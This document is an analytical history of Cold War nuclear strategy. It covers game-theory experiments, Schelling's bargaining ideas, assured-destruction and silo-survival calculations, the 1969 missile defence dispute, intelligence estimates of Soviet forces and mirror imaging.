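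This plan is not an equilibrium if the players know which play is the last. Nobody can punish a defection on the hundredth play, so both players should defect then. That removes the reason to cooperate on the ninety-ninth, and Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* follows the argument back to the first. Nash doubted that anyone could carry such reasoning through 100 steps. He expected players to behave as if the end were uncertain, with some aggression as it approached. If there is always at least a two-thirds chance of another play, his plan is an equilibrium even with these payoffs. Column could get 2 cents once by defecting, but would then get half a cent per play instead of 1 cent.

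Flood and Dresher published Nash's comments but kept their own interpretation. Nash's criticism of the design was stronger than their defense of it, since an experiment in which the same two people meet 100 times cannot show how they would play once. He suggested rotating the players and hiding earlier choices from them. The repeated play also limits what the experiment can show about nuclear war. Two countries in an arms race can respond each year to what the other has built, but a country whose surprise attack has disarmed its rival need not fear later punishment.

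An experiment with one pair of players competing for pennies could not show how people generally behave. In their 1957 textbook, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa conjectured that reasonable people would cooperate if they played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Lave (1960) reported that other experimenters had found little cooperation and judged the conjecture unsubstantiated. Lave got more cooperation and attributed the disagreement to differences in technique between economists and psychologists. If an experiment's design could change the result that much, strategists could hardly use it to predict how the Soviet government would act. Flood and Dresher had hoped that someone would resolve the dilemma with a better theory of non-zero-sum games, but nobody did.

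### Schelling's theory of bargaining

Schelling proposed what he called a reorientation of game theory in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He was interested in how people settle on one outcome when the mathematics allows many. In one of his problems, two people who cannot communicate each claim part of $100. They get what they claimed if the claims total no more than $100, and nothing otherwise. In whole dollars there are 101 ways to divide the money exactly, and each is an equilibrium. But an even split stands out, so each player can expect the other to expect it. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point.

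In another problem, three people each write the letters A, B and C in any order and try to produce the same list. If they chose at random, they would succeed once in 36 tries, but alphabetical order is an obvious choice. Roth points out that the problems were hypothetical and that Schelling described his respondents as an "unscientific sample".

Governments at war may also have to agree on limits without being able to negotiate them. Schelling argued that the easiest limits to keep would be conspicuous ones, such as a river, a frontier or a complete ban on nuclear weapons. A rule allowing only small nuclear weapons would be harder to keep, because no particular size stands out.

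His answer to the problem of chicken was commitment. If A attacks first and B can see it, B must choose between its worst and second-worst outcomes, so it gives way. A player can therefore gain by removing its own ability to retreat, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it, if the other player sees this in time. If both sides do it at once, they end up in a war that neither wanted.

Nuclear threats posed a harder problem, because a government that carried one out would destroy itself. Schelling's solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government can take steps, such as sending troops into a disputed area, that create some risk of a war nobody chooses, without threatening to start one deliberately. Suppose a territory is worth 10 to its defender and 5 to a challenger, and each would lose 200 in a war. The defender would never choose certain war over losing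 the territory, but would accept a risk of up to 5 per cent to keep it, since 5 per cent of 200 is 10. The challenger would accept a risk of only up to 2.5 per cent, so a risk of 4 per cent should make it back down.

In practice neither side knows the other's numbers. A challenger that values the territory at 12 will accept a risk of 6 per cent and outlast the defender. Both sides may also misjudge how much risk they have created.

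Given the rankings in the table, it is a theorem that a player who visibly moves first wins at chicken. No theorem establishes that Soviet leaders ranked the outcomes that way, would notice an American commitment, or would find the same limits conspicuous. Schelling argued for claims of that kind from examples, analogies and small experiments. The bargaining tactics he recommended in a later book, *Arms and Influence* (1966), have a poor record, and Zagare cites studies of large numbers of disputes that cast doubt on them.

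Zagare also accuses Schelling of using rationality inconsistently, since Schelling's leaders are rational when a threat deters them but must seem irrational enough to carry out a suicidal threat of their own. A threat that leaves something to chance avoids part of this difficulty, because the leader only has to choose a risk of war rather than war itself. He may still have a strong reason to stop before the risk gets large.

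### How much did game theory influence policy?

Wohlstetter maintained that strategists had hardly used game theory, and his best-known work, the air base study, fits that claim because its conclusions rested on distances, costs and bomber losses. Its plan to use refuelling bases irregularly resembles a mixed strategy, but commanders had tried to be unpredictable long before von Neumann's work on game theory. Amadae thinks game theory had a profound influence, but writes in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan* (2018) that by the 1960s RAND's staff had become disenchanted with it because it had failed to produce a science of warfare. According to Zagare, international relations scholars then almost stopped applying game theory to national security until the late 1970s.

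Von Neumann's views are weak evidence that game theory drove policy. He thought nuclear war with the Soviet Union was inevitable and favoured attacking first. The economist Alexander Field attributes this to the prisoner's dilemma. But Zagare shows that moving first brings no advantage in that game, because the other side sees the attack and attacks too. The game of chicken would fit von Neumann's advice better, but nobody has established that he had either game in mind.

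Amadae (2015) argues in *Deterrence* that reasoning from the prisoner's dilemma eventually shaped American doctrine. In this account, Schelling assumed that both powers wanted peace but could not be sure of each other, so he modelled their relations as a prisoner's dilemma. He wanted each to keep a second-strike force. In Amadae's view, Schelling's own premises undermined this position, because retaliation achieves nothing once deterrence has failed. A purely rational leader would not retaliate, so the threat to do so is not credible. The way to make it credible is to prepare for a nuclear war that one might win. President Carter, who had hoped to reduce nuclear arms, signed Presidential Directive 59 in 1980, which committed the United States to preparing for a prolonged nuclear war.

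This shows that the doctrine is consistent with a certain kind of game theory, but not that officials derived it from game theory. A general with no mathematical training could also doubt that a president would carry out a suicidal threat. Amadae traces Carter's directive to the ideas of James Schlesinger, defense secretary under Nixon, whose 1974 guidance had already called for limited nuclear options. Amadae also holds that secure forces on both sides, and the arms agreement that followed, had removed any trace of a prisoner's dilemma by the early 1970s. If so, officials either kept using a model that no longer fitted or had other reasons for the doctrine. Records of officials reasoning from the game would help to show which explanation is right. Amadae and Zagare also disagree about whether Schelling started from the prisoner's dilemma, as Amadae says, or from chicken, as Zagare says,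 which complicates any account of the game's influence.

Game theory more plausibly influenced how people described their problems. Williams thought its greatest contribution so far was "an intangible one", a framework for thinking about conflicts too complicated to solve. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal, whom Amadae quotes, wrote in 1989 that the power of deterrence theory was "conceptual, not mathematical". But they thought it had influenced American foreign policy more than any rival theory had.

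Zagare believes that later mathematics fixed much of what was wrong with the early models. He keeps the rankings of the prisoner's dilemma but lets a state that has waited retaliate if the other attacks. He also considers only threats that a state would want to carry out when the time came. Two equilibria remain. In one, both states attack at once. In the other, which is better for both, they wait and would retaliate if attacked. Peace between rational enemies is therefore possible in the model, although Zagare grants that this does not make it robust or nearly certain.

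The result depends on the assumption that a state prefers war to defeat without retaliation. If its preferences are instead those in the game of chicken, a state that has been attacked would rather not retaliate, and its threat fails. Which assumption is right depends on what a leader would want to do after a nuclear attack had destroyed much of the country, and no government has faced that decision.

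## How precisely could the outcome of a nuclear war be calculated?

Nobody could calculate whether a leader would retaliate, but the damage his weapons would do looked more like an engineering problem, and analysts estimated it numerically throughout the Cold War. Errors in the data had little effect on their estimates of damage to cities, but a much larger effect on their estimates of how many missiles would survive a first strike. In 1969, two experts who agreed on the arithmetic gave estimates of missile survival that differed by a factor of five.

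### Assured destruction

Assured destruction was McNamara's standard for sizing the American nuclear force. It required that the United States still be able to kill 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry after a Soviet first strike. Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith published the supporting calculations in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), and the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the book gives two of the results. Enthoven and Smith counted only warheads that reached their targets, and converted them into an equivalent number of one-megaton warheads.

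| One-megaton equivalents delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |

The first 100 warheads would kill about 37 million people, and the next 100 only about 15 million more. Enthoven and Smith found that beyond 200 warheads, the extra damage was small compared with the expense. The damage curve flattens because a planner targets the largest cities first, so each additional warhead hits a smaller one. The NRDC, an American environmental group that later built its own simulation of nuclear war, called the bend in the curve "McNamara's knee".

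These figures cannot explain why the United States built as many missiles as it did. If each of its 1,054 land-based missiles in silos had carried one such warhead, four-fifths of the missiles could have been destroyed or failed and 200 warheads would still have reached their targets, without any help from submarines or bombers. Leitenberg (2026) notes that both superpowers have long had so many weapons that plausible losses could not leave them with too few for this purpose. McNamara conceded that American superiority was greater than he had planned and more than the country needed, and said he had been insuring against a Soviet build-up. The calculation was more useful for refusing further requests, since he could show that more warheads would add little.

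No one calculated the 20 to 25 per cent standard either. Enthoven and Smith called it a "judgment" that McNamara had reached and that the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted. They had no evidence that Soviet leaders would attack if they expected to lose 10 per cent of their people but not if they expected to lose 20 per cent. The standard falls close to where the curve flattens, which suggests that it was based as much on the diminishing returns from further spending as on what would deter the Soviet government.

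As estimates of damage, though, the figures were fairly robust, because cities are large and do not move. If half of the 200 warheads fail to arrive, the share of the population killed falls only from 21 to 15 per cent. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, which the Office of Technology Assessment prepared for Congress in 1979, notes that slight errors in the yield or accuracy of Soviet weapons hardly matter in an estimate of civilian deaths but matter a great deal in a comparison of the two sides' forces. The larger error in the city calculations was probably an underestimate, because military planners left out fire, which the 1979 study describes as much harder to predict than blast.

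### The odds of destroying a silo

A missile silo is an underground concrete shelter. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) estimates that to destroy a silo of the type that housed the American Minuteman missile, a half-megaton warhead has to explode within roughly 300 metres of it. This distance is the warhead's lethal radius (LR). Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the target within which half of the warheads land.

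If the misses scatter around the target in a bell-shaped pattern, equally in every direction, the chance of missing by more than a distance r is exp(−r²/2σ²), where σ measures the scatter. That chance is one half when r equals the CEP, so we can also write it as 0.5^((r/CEP)²). A warhead destroys the silo if it misses by less than the lethal radius, and the probability of this is

P = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²).

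When the lethal radius equals the CEP, P is 0.5. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) used the formula, which RAND's analysts already called familiar, in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* to argue for sheltering bombers against future missiles. They expected those missiles to have a CEP of about three nautical miles. A 500-kiloton bomb could destroy a bomber in the open from nearly that far away, so the chance of destroying it was about one half. A strong underground shelter would cut the lethal radius to 3,600 feet and the chance to less than 3 per cent. Wohlstetter and Hoffman warned that the shelters would not work against accurate weapons. By 1983 the best Soviet missiles had an estimated CEP of 250 metres.

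Suppose an attacker sends two warheads at each of 1,000 silos, and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of working. If the lethal radius is 1.5 times the CEP (the median miss distance), a working warhead destroys its silo 79 per cent of the time, so each warhead sent has a 63 per cent chance of destroying the silo (0.8 × 0.79). A silo survives both warheads with probability 0.37², or about 0.136, and about 136 silos survive. If the lethal radius only equals the CEP, each warhead sent has a 40 per cent chance of destroying the silo, the probability of surviving both is 0.6², and 360 silos survive. With a lethal radius of 300 metres, the increase in surviving silos comes entirely from a median miss of 300 metres instead of 200.

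### What no test could settle

The calculation treats the warheads as independent, like rolls of a die. If the expected number of surviving silos is 136, chance alone will usually leave between about 114 and 157. An error that many warheads share can move the result much further. For example, if an attacker's maps place a whole field of silos 20 metres too far south, his warheads will all miss in the same direction. Winds over the target and errors in the model of the earth's gravity have similar effects. As Bunn and Tsipis put it, an attack with 2,000 warheads amounts to 2,000 trials of a random error but only one trial of an error common to all of them. A shared miss of less than about 100 metres would do the attacker little harm, but Bunn and Tsipis thought a larger one was possible.

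Flight tests could reveal only some of these errors. A missile often cost more than $10 million, so the United States usually tested a new type 25 to 30 times in the first stages of deployment and then five to ten times a year. The test missiles flew from California to Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll with some of the calmest air in the world. In a war, missiles would have flown over the Arctic, through a different gravity field. Most Soviet tests covered 6,500 kilometres, while many wartime flights would have covered nearly 10,000.

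Even for reliability, which engineers could also study on the ground, so few test flights leave a wide margin of error. If 24 of 30 test missiles work, the true reliability could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 90 per cent. In the worked case with the more accurate warheads, raising reliability alone from 60 to 90 per cent cuts the number of surviving silos from 277 to 84.

Nobody had ever exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion, so engineers estimated the strength of silos from theory and scale models. They thought that a Minuteman silo could withstand up to 2,000 pounds per square inch of blast pressure, but had few measurements from nuclear tests at pressures above 200. Warheads could also fall well short of their predicted energy, as a new one for the Minuteman III did in its first three tests.

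No one had tested how warheads would affect one another either. If two arrive together, radiation from the first explosion destroys the second. If the second arrives a little later, it meets a fireball, violent winds and debris that can take 20 minutes to fall. Analysts call this fratricide. The attacker can wait for the air to clear, but the defender may then launch some of its missiles before the second wave arrives, because a missile rising slowly through dust is damaged much less than a warhead descending at six kilometres a second.

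The defender might also launch everything before the first warhead lands. The United States renounced this policy, known as launch on warning, because a false alarm could start a war. But a Soviet planner could not count on the Americans to hold their fire during the nearly 30 minutes between detection and impact. Whether they would was unsettled enough that the American arms control agency commissioned a study of the feasibility of launch on warning, McDonnell Douglas' *Arms Control Implications of Strategic Offensive Weapon Systems* (1971).

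Bunn and Tsipis estimated how much some of these problems could matter. In their hypothetical attack, the Soviet Union used two warheads against each Minuteman silo, and each warhead had a reliability of 75 per cent. The formula predicts that the attack would destroy 72 per cent of the silos, close to the figure the Joint Chiefs of Staff were using.

| What turns out badly for the attacker | Silos destroyed |
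| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 72% |
| CEP 10% larger than estimated | 66% |
| Reliability 10% lower | 67% |
| Explosive yield 25% lower | 66% |
| Silos 20% stronger | 68% |
| Light fratricide | 65% |
| All of these | 45% |
| All of these and a shared miss of about 280 metres | 31% |

None of these estimates allows for missiles that escape between the two waves. Bunn and Tsipis concluded that the most anyone could realistically say was that the attack would probably destroy between 50 and 90 per cent of the force. They called it "grotesquely misleading" to quote two significant figures without the uncertainty.

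Their own margins of 10 or 20 per cent were judgements, and everything is unlikely to go wrong at once. Their more important point is that the attacker's caution is the one that matters. American planners who did not know how accurate a Soviet missile was prudently assumed that its accuracy was good. A Soviet planner deciding whether to attack would have to allow for it being bad, because even a moderate failure would leave hundreds of American missiles to strike back. This assumes a cautious Soviet government, and RAND had used Pearl Harbor to argue against relying on an enemy's caution. But Japan had not faced retaliation on anything like this scale.

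### The missile defence dispute of 1969

In March 1969 the Nixon administration gave up on defending American cities against a Soviet attack and proposed Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile system to protect Minuteman silos instead. Its supporters had to show that the silos would soon need protecting. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, predicted that possibly "fewer than 100" of more than 1,000 American missiles would survive an attack in 1975, according to The Press' *Effect Of Nuclear Attack Estimated* (1969). He assumed that the Soviets, who had a little over 200 of their large SS-9 missiles at the time, would have 500 by 1975, with three warheads each.

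Wohlstetter, who supported Safeguard, estimated that 5 per cent of the Minutemen would survive. George Rathjens, a former Pentagon weapons analyst who opposed it, estimated 25 per cent or more. Rathjens later called the mathematics "essentially trivial" in the Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), a newsletter from a group that had opposed Safeguard. He attributed the difference to judgements about what the Soviets would have in six years. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky had similarly told the Senate in 1969 that the disagreement was about the accuracy and reliability of Soviet warheads, the strength of the silos and how the Soviets would aim.

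One of the disputed assumptions was "reprogramming", in which the attacker notices that a missile has failed and sends another at the same target. Suppose, for illustration, that the Soviets have 420 SS-9s, with 1,260 warheads between them, to use against 1,000 silos, that 80 per cent of the missiles work, and that a working warhead destroys its silo 95 per cent of the time. Without reprogramming, 740 silos face one warhead and 260 face two, and about 19 per cent of the silos survive. With perfect reprogramming, the attacker can send a working warhead at every silo, and only about 5 per cent survive. If the warheads are less accurate and destroy a silo only 80 per cent of the time, 30 per cent survive without reprogramming and 20 per cent with it. The same formula can therefore produce results close to both experts' estimates, depending on inputs that nobody could check. Davis (1973) later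 had to reconstruct the calculations of Wohlstetter, Rathjens and Foster to clarify what each had assumed.

Rathjens thought that the argument over survival rates missed the main question. He told the Senate that Minuteman would become vulnerable sometime in the 1970s, but that Safeguard would then do very little to protect it, because it had few interceptors and depended on a few large radars that the Soviets could attack. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the government on weapons, argued that Safeguard was therefore a poor investment, since the silos would survive a small Soviet force without it and a large enough force would overwhelm it. If those two sizes differed by only about 10 per cent, the Soviets would have to build almost exactly the right number of missiles for Safeguard to be useful.

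In November 1969 Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America, of which he was a member, to examine his opponents' professional conduct. The opponents refused to take part. The society's council voted eight to five to publish the resulting report, and two of the eight had helped to draft it. The report filled the September 1971 issue of the society's journal. It began with professional guidelines, followed by a long critique of the debate that approved of Wohlstetter's work and condemned that of Rathjens and several others.

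Rathjens had made mistakes. He admitted wrongly saying that Wohlstetter assumed perfect reprogramming, when Wohlstetter had assumed that 15 per cent of failures could not be replaced. Howard Margolis, an analyst who had written a long account of the debate, thought that Rathjens had also overstated how safe Minuteman would be under conservative assumptions, though Rathjens had publicly retreated from that claim two months before the Senate voted. But Margolis considered the report biased because it spent pages on points that did not affect Rathjens's estimate. One member of the committee had been a Pentagon official during the debate and had earlier lost a position of responsibility because of Rathjens.

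Members of the society argued about the report in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972). Truman Botts, who directed an association of mathematical societies, praised its guidelines and said that publishing them with the critique had taken courage. Douglas Brooks also liked the guidelines, but accused the committee of "choosing an inappropriate framework". The calculations were meant to decide how much protection Minuteman needed as part of a force that also included submarines and bombers, and he thought neither side had addressed that question properly. Leslie Edie, the society's vice-president, replied that the committee knew this and had needed to limit its work. His reply is a fair defence of a narrow technical review, but a weak justification for publicly condemning people over differences that did not decide the policy.

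Wohlstetter had a reasonable point about reprogramming. Most failures happen early in flight and are easy to detect, and later analysts thought that replacing failed missiles could raise an effective reliability of 80 per cent to about 90. Rathjens was more accurate about the timing of the threat. By December 1971 the Soviets still had no confirmed test of independently aimed warheads, which the SS-9 would have needed, and he said he would raise his estimate of the survivors. The Army finished only one of Safeguard's twelve planned sites. It became fully operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it.

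### The window of vulnerability

The threat that Wohlstetter and Foster had predicted became more plausible in late 1977, when the Soviets began testing a much more accurate guidance system. With a CEP of 250 metres and perfect reliability, the formula gives one warhead a 63 per cent chance of destroying a Minuteman silo and two warheads an 86 per cent chance. People rounded the second figure up to nearly 90 per cent of the silos and began to speak of a "window of vulnerability". Bunn and Tsipis wrote that this idea had dominated American strategic thinking for some years and had been the main justification for new weapons, including the large MX missile.

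The silos held only about a quarter of the American strategic force. The Soviets could not find the submarines, and they could not easily destroy the bombers and the silos in the same attack. Only missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach the bombers before they took off, and those missiles were too inaccurate to use against silos. If the Soviets fired everything at once, bombs would explode on the airfields at least 15 minutes before the land-based missiles reached the silos, and the Americans would have time to launch. Brooks had complained in 1971 that participants in the Safeguard debate were ignoring such interactions.

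In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft judged that the weakness of the silos mattered less while the submarines and bombers could survive. Worry about vulnerable silos had helped to justify the MX missile, but the Reagan administration proposed to put 100 MX missiles, each with ten warheads, into existing Minuteman silos. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that even if much went wrong, the Soviets could use 200 warheads to destroy 77 of these missiles, and with them 770 American warheads. The 1,000 Minuteman silos held only 2,100 warheads, so the MX gave the Soviets more reason to attack the silos.

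Bunn and Tsipis did not expect their reassuring result to last. If the Soviets halved the CEP of their warheads, two warheads per silo would destroy more than 80 per cent of the Minutemen even after allowing for some fratricide and bad luck, because a weapon twice as accurate as it needs to be can tolerate errors of 10 or 20 per cent.

### Counting the dead

Estimates of civilian deaths from an attack on the silos varied far more than estimates of silo survival. In the mid-1970s Defense Secretary Schlesinger gave senators a Pentagon calculation of about 800,000 deaths from an attack on all 1,054 silos. Drell and von Hippel (1976) report that he used it to argue that limited nuclear attacks need not cause massive civilian casualties. The calculation assumed one warhead per silo and extensive civil defenses that people would use. Bunn and Tsipis, who assumed more than 2,000 explosions near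 the ground, expected 20 to 40 million casualties.

Explosions at ground level produce much more local fallout, and the number of deaths depends heavily on how many people shelter from it. *The Effects of Nuclear War* compares several estimates of the deaths from an attack on missile silos. With two 550-kiloton warheads per silo, deaths rise from 1 per cent of the American population if both explode in the air to 3 per cent if one explodes at ground level. Other estimates, which assume three-megaton warheads, reach 8 to 10 per cent. An analyst can therefore make a limited nuclear war look much more or less deadly by changing the assumptions about where the warheads explode and how people behave.

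Pentagon analysts nevertheless gave such figures to the nearest million. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962) forecast 56 million American deaths if the Soviets struck only military targets, without warning and with ground bursts, and 75 million if they also struck cities. These were preliminary figures for a war four years away, fought with forces that neither side had finished building. The difference between them may be informative, because it suggests that most of the deaths would occur even if the Soviets spared cities. The last digit of each figure is spurious precision, meaning it is more exact than the inputs justify.

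Kahn went further in *On Thermonuclear War*, with a table that matched numbers of American dead to the years the economy would take to recover. The table treats recovery as depending on deaths alone, but two attacks that killed the same number of people could leave very different economies, depending on which factories survived and whether workers could still live near them. *The Effects of Nuclear War* lists housing among the major uncertainties, and adds that the events leading up to a war could change the outcome in ways its own estimates ignore. Kahn defended such numbers as a way to show people that some nuclear wars would be much worse than others, so that preparations could matter, but a rough ranking of outcomes would have been enough to make that point.

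## Why did American analysts misjudge the Soviet Union?

To estimate how many American missiles would survive an attack, analysts needed a figure for the Soviet force, which they took from American intelligence. In the 1950s the intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to overtake the United States in long-range bombers and then in long-range missiles, but it did neither when they expected. In the 1960s the agencies made the opposite mistake, predicting too few missiles. They also disagreed about what the Soviet leaders wanted the weapons for, which was much harder to check.

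### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the mid-1950s Americans feared a "bomber gap", meaning that the Soviet Union would soon have more long-range bombers than the United States. The Soviet Union never built them in large numbers. As late as October 1972 it had only about 195 heavy bombers and tankers, according to a declassified estimate on The Black Vault, a website that collects government documents.

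After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in 1957, the fear shifted to a "missile gap", and Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. The CIA prepared the government's official forecasts, called National Intelligence Estimates, with the State Department, the armed services and other agencies, any of which could record a dissent. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) shows that the agencies' 1960 forecasts differed widely. The table compares their forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers with a new estimate from September 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

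| Source of the estimate | Launchers in 1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| National Intelligence Estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

If the September figure was right, the CIA's forecast for 1961 was 6 to 15 times too high. The highest forecast came from the Air Force, which would receive much of the money for matching Soviet missiles. The lowest came from the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for funds. This pattern looks like self-interest, though the table alone can't prove it.

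The estimate fell because the Americans could now see more of the Soviet Union. Censors have removed the passages explaining how, but the first successful American photographic satellite had flown in August 1960. Analysts positively identified ICBM bases for the first time, partly by their resemblance to launch sites at the Soviet test range. Many suspected sites turned out to have no missiles. The analysts believed they had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be.

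The analysts could now build a forecast from things they had counted. Each base had eight launchers. They reached their high figure for 1963, 121 launchers, by assuming 25 existing launchers, eight bases under construction and four more soon to follow (12 × 8 + 25). They reached their low figure, 74, by assuming 10 existing launchers and eight new bases in all (8 × 8 + 10). Some of these bases were still guesses, but a later photograph could show whether they existed.

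The CIA overestimated Soviet missile numbers without assuming that Moscow would build missiles as fast as it could, which is a common explanation for the missile gap. In June 1961 the official figure was still 50 to 100 launchers. According to a memo published by the Office of the Historian, this figure reflected belief in a "relatively steady though deliberately paced program" to deploy the first Soviet ICBM. That missile was powerful and reliable, but too cumbersome to deploy on a large scale. By the time of the memo, analysts thought Soviet leaders had decided around 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller model. The earlier forecasts had wrongly assumed that because the missile worked, the Soviet Union would deploy it in quantity. Soviet propaganda encouraged the mistake by boasting of great ICBM strength.

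The Soviet Union had meanwhile built about 250 to 300 launchers for missiles that could hit Europe but not the United States. The earlier American estimate of their number had been roughly right.

### When the estimates became too low

The 1963 estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* described a government trying to build the forces it considered appropriate for supporting its policies, deterring the West and fighting a war if one came. Later forecasts of Soviet forces were too low. *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, the CIA's history of the estimates, attributes this to analysts' failure to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. Forecasts for the next year or so were more accurate than those for several years ahead.

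By October 1972 the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers, against 1,054 American ones. If it had about 100 in mid-1963, as the 1961 forecast suggested, it then added roughly 150 a year. In 1961 the analysts had thought it could add 100 launchers a year from about 1963, "or possibly even 150". So the Soviet Union built about as fast as they had thought possible, but only after it had a missile it wanted to deploy.

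Wohlstetter pointed out the underestimates in 1974, in reply to critics who blamed the arms race on American exaggeration. The underestimates do not excuse the missile gap, but they are evidence against the idea that American analysts always overestimated the Soviet threat.

### Mirror imaging and limited nuclear war

Analysts could eventually count missiles, but they could not observe how Soviet leaders would behave in a nuclear war. When predicting that behavior, they were prone to mirror imaging, the assumption that an opponent reasons and values outcomes as the analyst would.

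The theory of limited nuclear war assumed that Soviet commanders would reason as American strategists did. If NATO were losing a war in Europe, for example, the United States might fire ten nuclear weapons at Soviet airfields, hoping to show resolve while sparing cities. For this to limit the war, Soviet commanders would have to notice that the attack was small, take it as an offer to limit the war rather than the start of something larger, and want to accept. They would also need weapons and communications that allowed a small reply, and the Americans would have to recognise that reply as restrained. American strategists could find each step reasonable without any evidence that Soviet generals would.

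Few strategists were well placed to check their assumptions about the Soviet Union. Lambeth writes in *How to Think About Soviet Military Doctrine* that, for most of the 1960s and 1970s, Western study of that doctrine was largely confined to a small group of area specialists. Strauch did consider national differences in a 1976 RAND paper, *Information and Perception in Limited Strategic Conflict*. He expected the Soviet Union's collective leadership to be stable and conservative but not very adaptable, and concluded that this gave the United States a relative advantage in a limited war. But American flexibility would help keep a war limited only if the Soviet Union also accepted limits.

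Schlesinger, whose 1974 guidance had called for limited options, later defended them in an interview for Hines's *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995). He had hoped that the Soviets would not escalate after a selective American strike. Even if they thought a nuclear war could not be limited, he argued, American plans for small strikes would deter them because they would expect any strike to lead to all-out war. This is a reasonable argument for threatening small strikes but a poor one for launching them, since the president would then be relying on restraint from people who thought a nuclear war could not be limited.

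### Strategic culture

In *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, a RAND report, Jack Snyder (1977) argued that Soviet history, institutions and politics had produced a distinctive approach to nuclear strategy. He argued that Soviet leaders might not observe American limits on targets and weapons, because American ideas of limited war conflicted with deeply rooted Soviet beliefs. He introduced the term "strategic culture", which he defined as "the sum of ideas, conditioned emotional responses, and patterns of habitual behaviour" that a country's strategic community shares (quoted in E-International Relations). The term broadly means the beliefs and habits about force that a military and political elite acquires from its country's history and institutions.

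The Soviet Union looked more warlike than the United States partly because American readers often compared Soviet officers explaining how to fight a war with American civilians explaining how to prevent one. As Hines explains, the Soviet Union treated war as a matter for generals and published what they wrote, while in the United States political scientists and lawyers received most of the public attention. American war planners also wrote about fighting, but in secret.

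Snyder also cautioned that the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, and that even deep beliefs could change, though slowly, as technology and circumstances changed. In a crisis, he wrote, Soviet leaders might respond to immediate temptations and constraints whatever their doctrine recommended. He was therefore warning American planners not to count on Soviet restraint, rather than predicting that the Soviets would always escalate.

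Nathan Leites, also at RAND, had studied Bolshevik writings in the early 1950s to work out the rules the Politburo followed. Ken Booth, a British scholar, extended the criticism to the whole profession in *Strategy and Ethnocentrism* (1979), arguing that strategists habitually saw other countries through the assumptions of their own.

### Team B

Analysts who rejected mirror imaging could still misjudge the Soviet Union. In 1976 the director of Central Intelligence gave a group of outside experts access to secret material and asked them to write an alternative to the official estimate. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the group, which became known as Team B. Its members were chosen because they took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat. They called mirror imaging "perhaps the single gravest cause of misunderstanding" in the official estimates.

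Team B argued that analysts had wrongly assumed the Soviets shared the American belief that nuclear weapons exist to deter. It saw a Soviet drive for superiority and linked it to the aim of being able to fight and win a nuclear war. Hines agrees that the Soviets wanted superiority and saw no contradiction between deterring a war and preparing to fight one, but he found little evidence that informed Soviet leaders expected to win.

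Hines accuses Team B and like-minded analysts of mirror imaging, which they themselves condemned. He argues that they wanted the United States to prepare to fight and survive a nuclear war, but found this awkward to say openly, so they described the Soviet Union as already doing so. A senior American strategist who had worked on the estimates admitted to Hines that frustration with American policy had influenced his enthusiasm for this picture. One admission cannot establish what every member of Team B was thinking, but it shows how an analyst could reject mirror imaging and still project his own preferences onto the enemy.

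### What Soviet officers and planners said afterwards

Hines had spent about nine years among the US government's analysts of the Soviet Union, and from 1990 he went to Moscow to interview the people they had been writing about. He published interviews with 22 former Soviet officers, planners and defence officials, and with seven Americans. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) reported the findings to the Pentagon office that had paid for much of the work.

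The Soviet military had little hope of winning a nuclear war. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) cites a 1968 Defence Ministry study which found that the Soviet Union could not win one even by striking first. During an exercise in 1972, officers told the leadership that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of industry. When they asked Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, to press a button for a practice launch, he trembled and wanted to know whether it was definitely an exercise.

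Nearly all the Soviet interviewees said they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first. Part of their reasoning was mirror imaging, this time by the Soviets, who assumed that the Americans thought as they did. In the mid-1960s the Soviet General Staff put missiles in full-scale silos and set off conventional explosives in the ground nearby to imitate nuclear explosions. In some soils, a blast a kilometre away could push a silo three metres out of the ground. The Soviets counted a missile as destroyed if it could not be launched within hours, and by that standard explosions at ground level worked far better than explosions in the air. The Americans wanted permanent damage that a satellite could see, and preferred air bursts.

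Soviet officers assumed that American scientists had run similar tests and reached the same conclusion. Their satellite photographs then showed American silos with fairly weak covers, grouped close together. The General Staff concluded that these silos were not meant to survive an attack, so the missiles inside had to be for a first strike. In 1969, Wohlstetter and Rathjens were disputing whether these same silos would survive an attack.

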